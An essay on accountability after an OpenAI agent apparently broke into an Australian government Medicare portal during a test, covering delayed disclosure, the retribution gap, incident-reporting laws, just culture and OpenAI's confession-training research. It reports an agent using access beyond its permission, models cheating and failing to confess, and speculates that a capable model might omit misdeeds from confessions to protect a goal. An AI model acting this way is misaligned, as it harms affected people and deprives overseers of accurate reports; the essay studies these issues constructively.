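The September email reported a "security vulnerability" and disclosed that an OpenAI model had used it, but it read like a routine tip about a flaw in somebody else's server. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explains that people at the company were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That would have been enough for a repair, but ministers also needed to know that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system, and they had to answer to the public for it.

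Kwon apologized at the hearing and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have shared what it knew sooner. This is a fairly good account by restorative standards, since he explained both what the company did wrong and why the delay seemed sensible at the time. He also described specific changes, including immediate notice to affected parties and live monitoring of models in training. The best evidence of change was that the company had recently told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, though that is only one case and the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time.

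The hearing was still very different from a restorative meeting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead. Legislators asked the questions. In New Zealand's response to the surgical mesh injuries, patients and the responsible organizations jointly agreed on actions and how to oversee them. OpenAI chose most of its own remedies, and the Australian public has to rely largely on the company's word that they are working.

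### When no one fits the punishment

Some Australians wanted more than an apology. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks AI company leaders should face criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

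The philosopher John Danaher predicted this sort of frustration in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). He argues that when something causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots take over more of the work, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot isn't a fitting target for retribution, and its makers may not be either, because they may not have intended or foreseen what it did. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. The law can make a company pay compensation without proof of fault, but that doesn't satisfy a wish for deserved punishment. Danaher worries that people will punish scapegoats, or lose respect for the law if it refuses to. He also thinks the gap gives opponents of retribution a chance to argue for alternatives.

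Steven Kraaijeveld replied in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) that people's wish for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares this wish to an implicit bias, which people should try to control once they recognize it. If he is right, the retribution gap is a problem of managing feelings, not an injustice. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Danaher himself later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it.

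Kraaijeveld's reply seems right about cases where everyone took proper care, but it may be hard to follow in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that they could no longer assign fault to an AI system, some moved part of the AI's share of the fault to the victim. Tigard's reply fits the Medicare case better, because people can criticize OpenAI without deciding whether the agent was culpable. The company ran an agent with weaker safeguards than its public models had, and people there then waited at least four weeks to tell Australia what had happened, a delay that can be judged without a new theory of responsibility.

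Australia may create an offence that would narrow the gap. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would punish the company for that failure, not for what the model did. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is only partly fair, because a gun owner can check the chamber in a few seconds, whereas no test reliably shows everything an agent will do. But a developer can check what the agent is able to reach. Courts would have to decide which precautions were reasonable while already knowing that the ones taken had failed.

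### Managing a machine

Reis-Dennis objects that a purely forward-looking response treats a wrongdoer as something to manage, like a machine. This objection has little force when the wrongdoer is an AI system. Retraining the agent or cutting off its internet access doesn't deny it the chance to feel guilty and be forgiven unless it is capable of guilt. Anyone who thinks AI systems might have moral standing could reasonably want more care taken with their interests, but this doesn't give us a reason to resent them.

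He also thinks that victims remain insulted if nobody expresses blame on their behalf. An agent that breaks into a portal to finish a research task probably doesn't express contempt for Australians, so it may not have insulted them. But a company can insult people, and OpenAI put its own wish for certainty ahead of Australia's need to know when it waited for a fuller account. Retraining the model would not make up for that, so it mattered that a person came to Sydney to apologize.

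The company's language could easily obscure this difference. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says that "our models took actions we did not intend". That may well be true of the intrusion, but a model did not make the decision to wait until September. Reis-Dennis's objection also still applies fully to employees. If an engineer knowingly switched off a safeguard to save time and the company responded only by changing her permissions, it would be treating her as one more component.

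### Who can report without fear

OpenAI chose to tell Australia about the intrusion. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that such notices were voluntary, and that both would welcome a legal duty to give them. Lawmakers who want companies to look for their own failures and admit them can learn from aviation.

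Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it reports of incidents, and its staff remove the names before sharing the reports. NASA doesn't regulate any of these people. The Federal Aviation Administration does, but it can't use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it generally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, a lack of competence, or people with another violation in the previous five years. The system therefore has a culpability line, but most people who have made an honest error can tell which side of it they are on.

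AI reporting laws, by contrast, place the duty on companies and offer them little or no relief from punishment. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. On the facts made public so far, the Medicare intrusion probably wouldn't qualify.

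The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether these rules would cover an unreleased model that broke into a website in Australia.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who is protected | Who learns |
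|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reporting | Individuals | The person who reports, if the violation was not deliberate | Anyone who reads the anonymized reports |
| California's AI law | Companies | Employees who disclose serious dangers; companies get confidentiality but no waiver | State officials, and the public through anonymized summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Companies | Employees who report breaches of the law; companies get confidentiality but no waiver | The AI Office and national authorities |
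| Australia's proposals | Companies | Possibly companies, through limits on how regulators use their reports | The government; wider sharing is unsettled |

A deadline would have shortened only part of OpenAI's delay. If California's 15 days had applied from August 12, the notice would have been due on August 27, two weeks before the email. Under Europe's five days, it would have been due 24 days before the email. Neither rule would have affected the 54 days before August 12, because the period starts only when the company knows. Severe penalties for what a company finds could even discourage it from searching its old records. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the records, and by penalizing companies more for failing to look than for what they promptly report.

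Australia has not settled how much to protect people and companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The government's rapid review recommended exploring such protections. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the government's November announcement did not address limits on how reported information could be used. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee later proposed a compromise in which regulators could not penalize a company based on information it was required to report, but could still investigate independently.

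The compromise would be hard to apply to the Medicare case. If nobody would have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email, almost any later investigation would depend on that email in some way. The law would have to specify whether a regulator may use evidence that it found only because of the report. Allowing this would leave companies with little protection, but prohibiting it could let a company escape penalties for a serious failure by reporting it first.

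There is also less reason to protect a company than a pilot. A pilot who reports a wrong turn could lose her livelihood and usually gained nothing from the mistake, whereas a company may have saved money by running an agent with weak safeguards. A law could waive some fines for companies that report incidents promptly and still require them to compensate anyone they harmed. It could also require the government to circulate anonymized accounts of the incidents, as NASA does. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, but private notices don't reach other organizations whose systems have the same flaws.

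### Just culture inside AI companies

A company can report only what its staff notice and pass on. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's work on safety engineering to AI. Dobbe argues that a model's design alone can't make it safe, because harm also depends on how people use it and on the institutions around it. He also concludes that blame gets in the way of safety, so organizations that build or use AI need a just culture.

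For example, OpenAI staff advised in June that the ExploitGym test could continue. An investigator who wanted to prevent a repeat would ask what they knew, who had the authority to stop an expensive test, and whether anyone had ever got into trouble for stopping one. Firing whoever was on call would lead the next person to write less down.

Dobbe's proposal is convincing for people like these, but it applies less easily to executives. Just culture developed partly to protect nurses and pilots, who work with equipment and schedules that other people choose. The leaders of an AI company choose the schedule and decide how much to spend on isolation and monitoring. They should be able to admit a bad decision without automatic dismissal, but they are far less able to argue that somebody else set the conditions. The safety benefits of just culture are also uncertain in AI, as they still are in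 hospitals.

### Training a model to confess

An agent may be able to report a problem before any employee notices it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI describe a way to encourage such reports. After a model answers a request, they ask it for a separate statement about whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training they reward this confession only for its honesty, and its score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the honest confession.

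Like the aviation waiver, this separates the report from the penalty. By contrast, penalizing a model for stating a bad intention can lead it to hide that intention.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as cheating and ignoring instructions. Averaged over the tests, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That sounds very low, but it isn't the share of misbehaviour that the model left out of its confessions. Suppose the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases (an invented figure). Then the share would be:

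share of misbehaviour not confessed = 4.4 / 20 = 22%

The training also made the confessions only modestly more honest, and the researchers present the method as a proof of concept. A confession comes after the act, so it can't prevent a break-in. A model can also confess only what it recognizes. Even an honest agent would have nothing to confess if it mistook the portal's files for public data, so an empty confession could reflect either a mistake or a successful deception.

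Developers will presumably use confessions to find bad behaviour and train it away, even if they don't lower the reward for the answer that contained it. A more capable model might infer this, and if it had a goal it was disposed to protect, it would then have a reason to leave things out of its confessions, much as staff say less in a restorative meeting if the organization can reopen the case against them. Researchers can measure how often this happens by testing models on misbehaviour they already know about, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to include.

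Even so, the method could be very useful for ordinary incidents. If the agent had recognized on June 19 that it had no permission to enter the Medicare portal, and had said so when it finished, OpenAI might have known that day instead of in August. Someone at the company would still have had to read the confession and call Services Australia.
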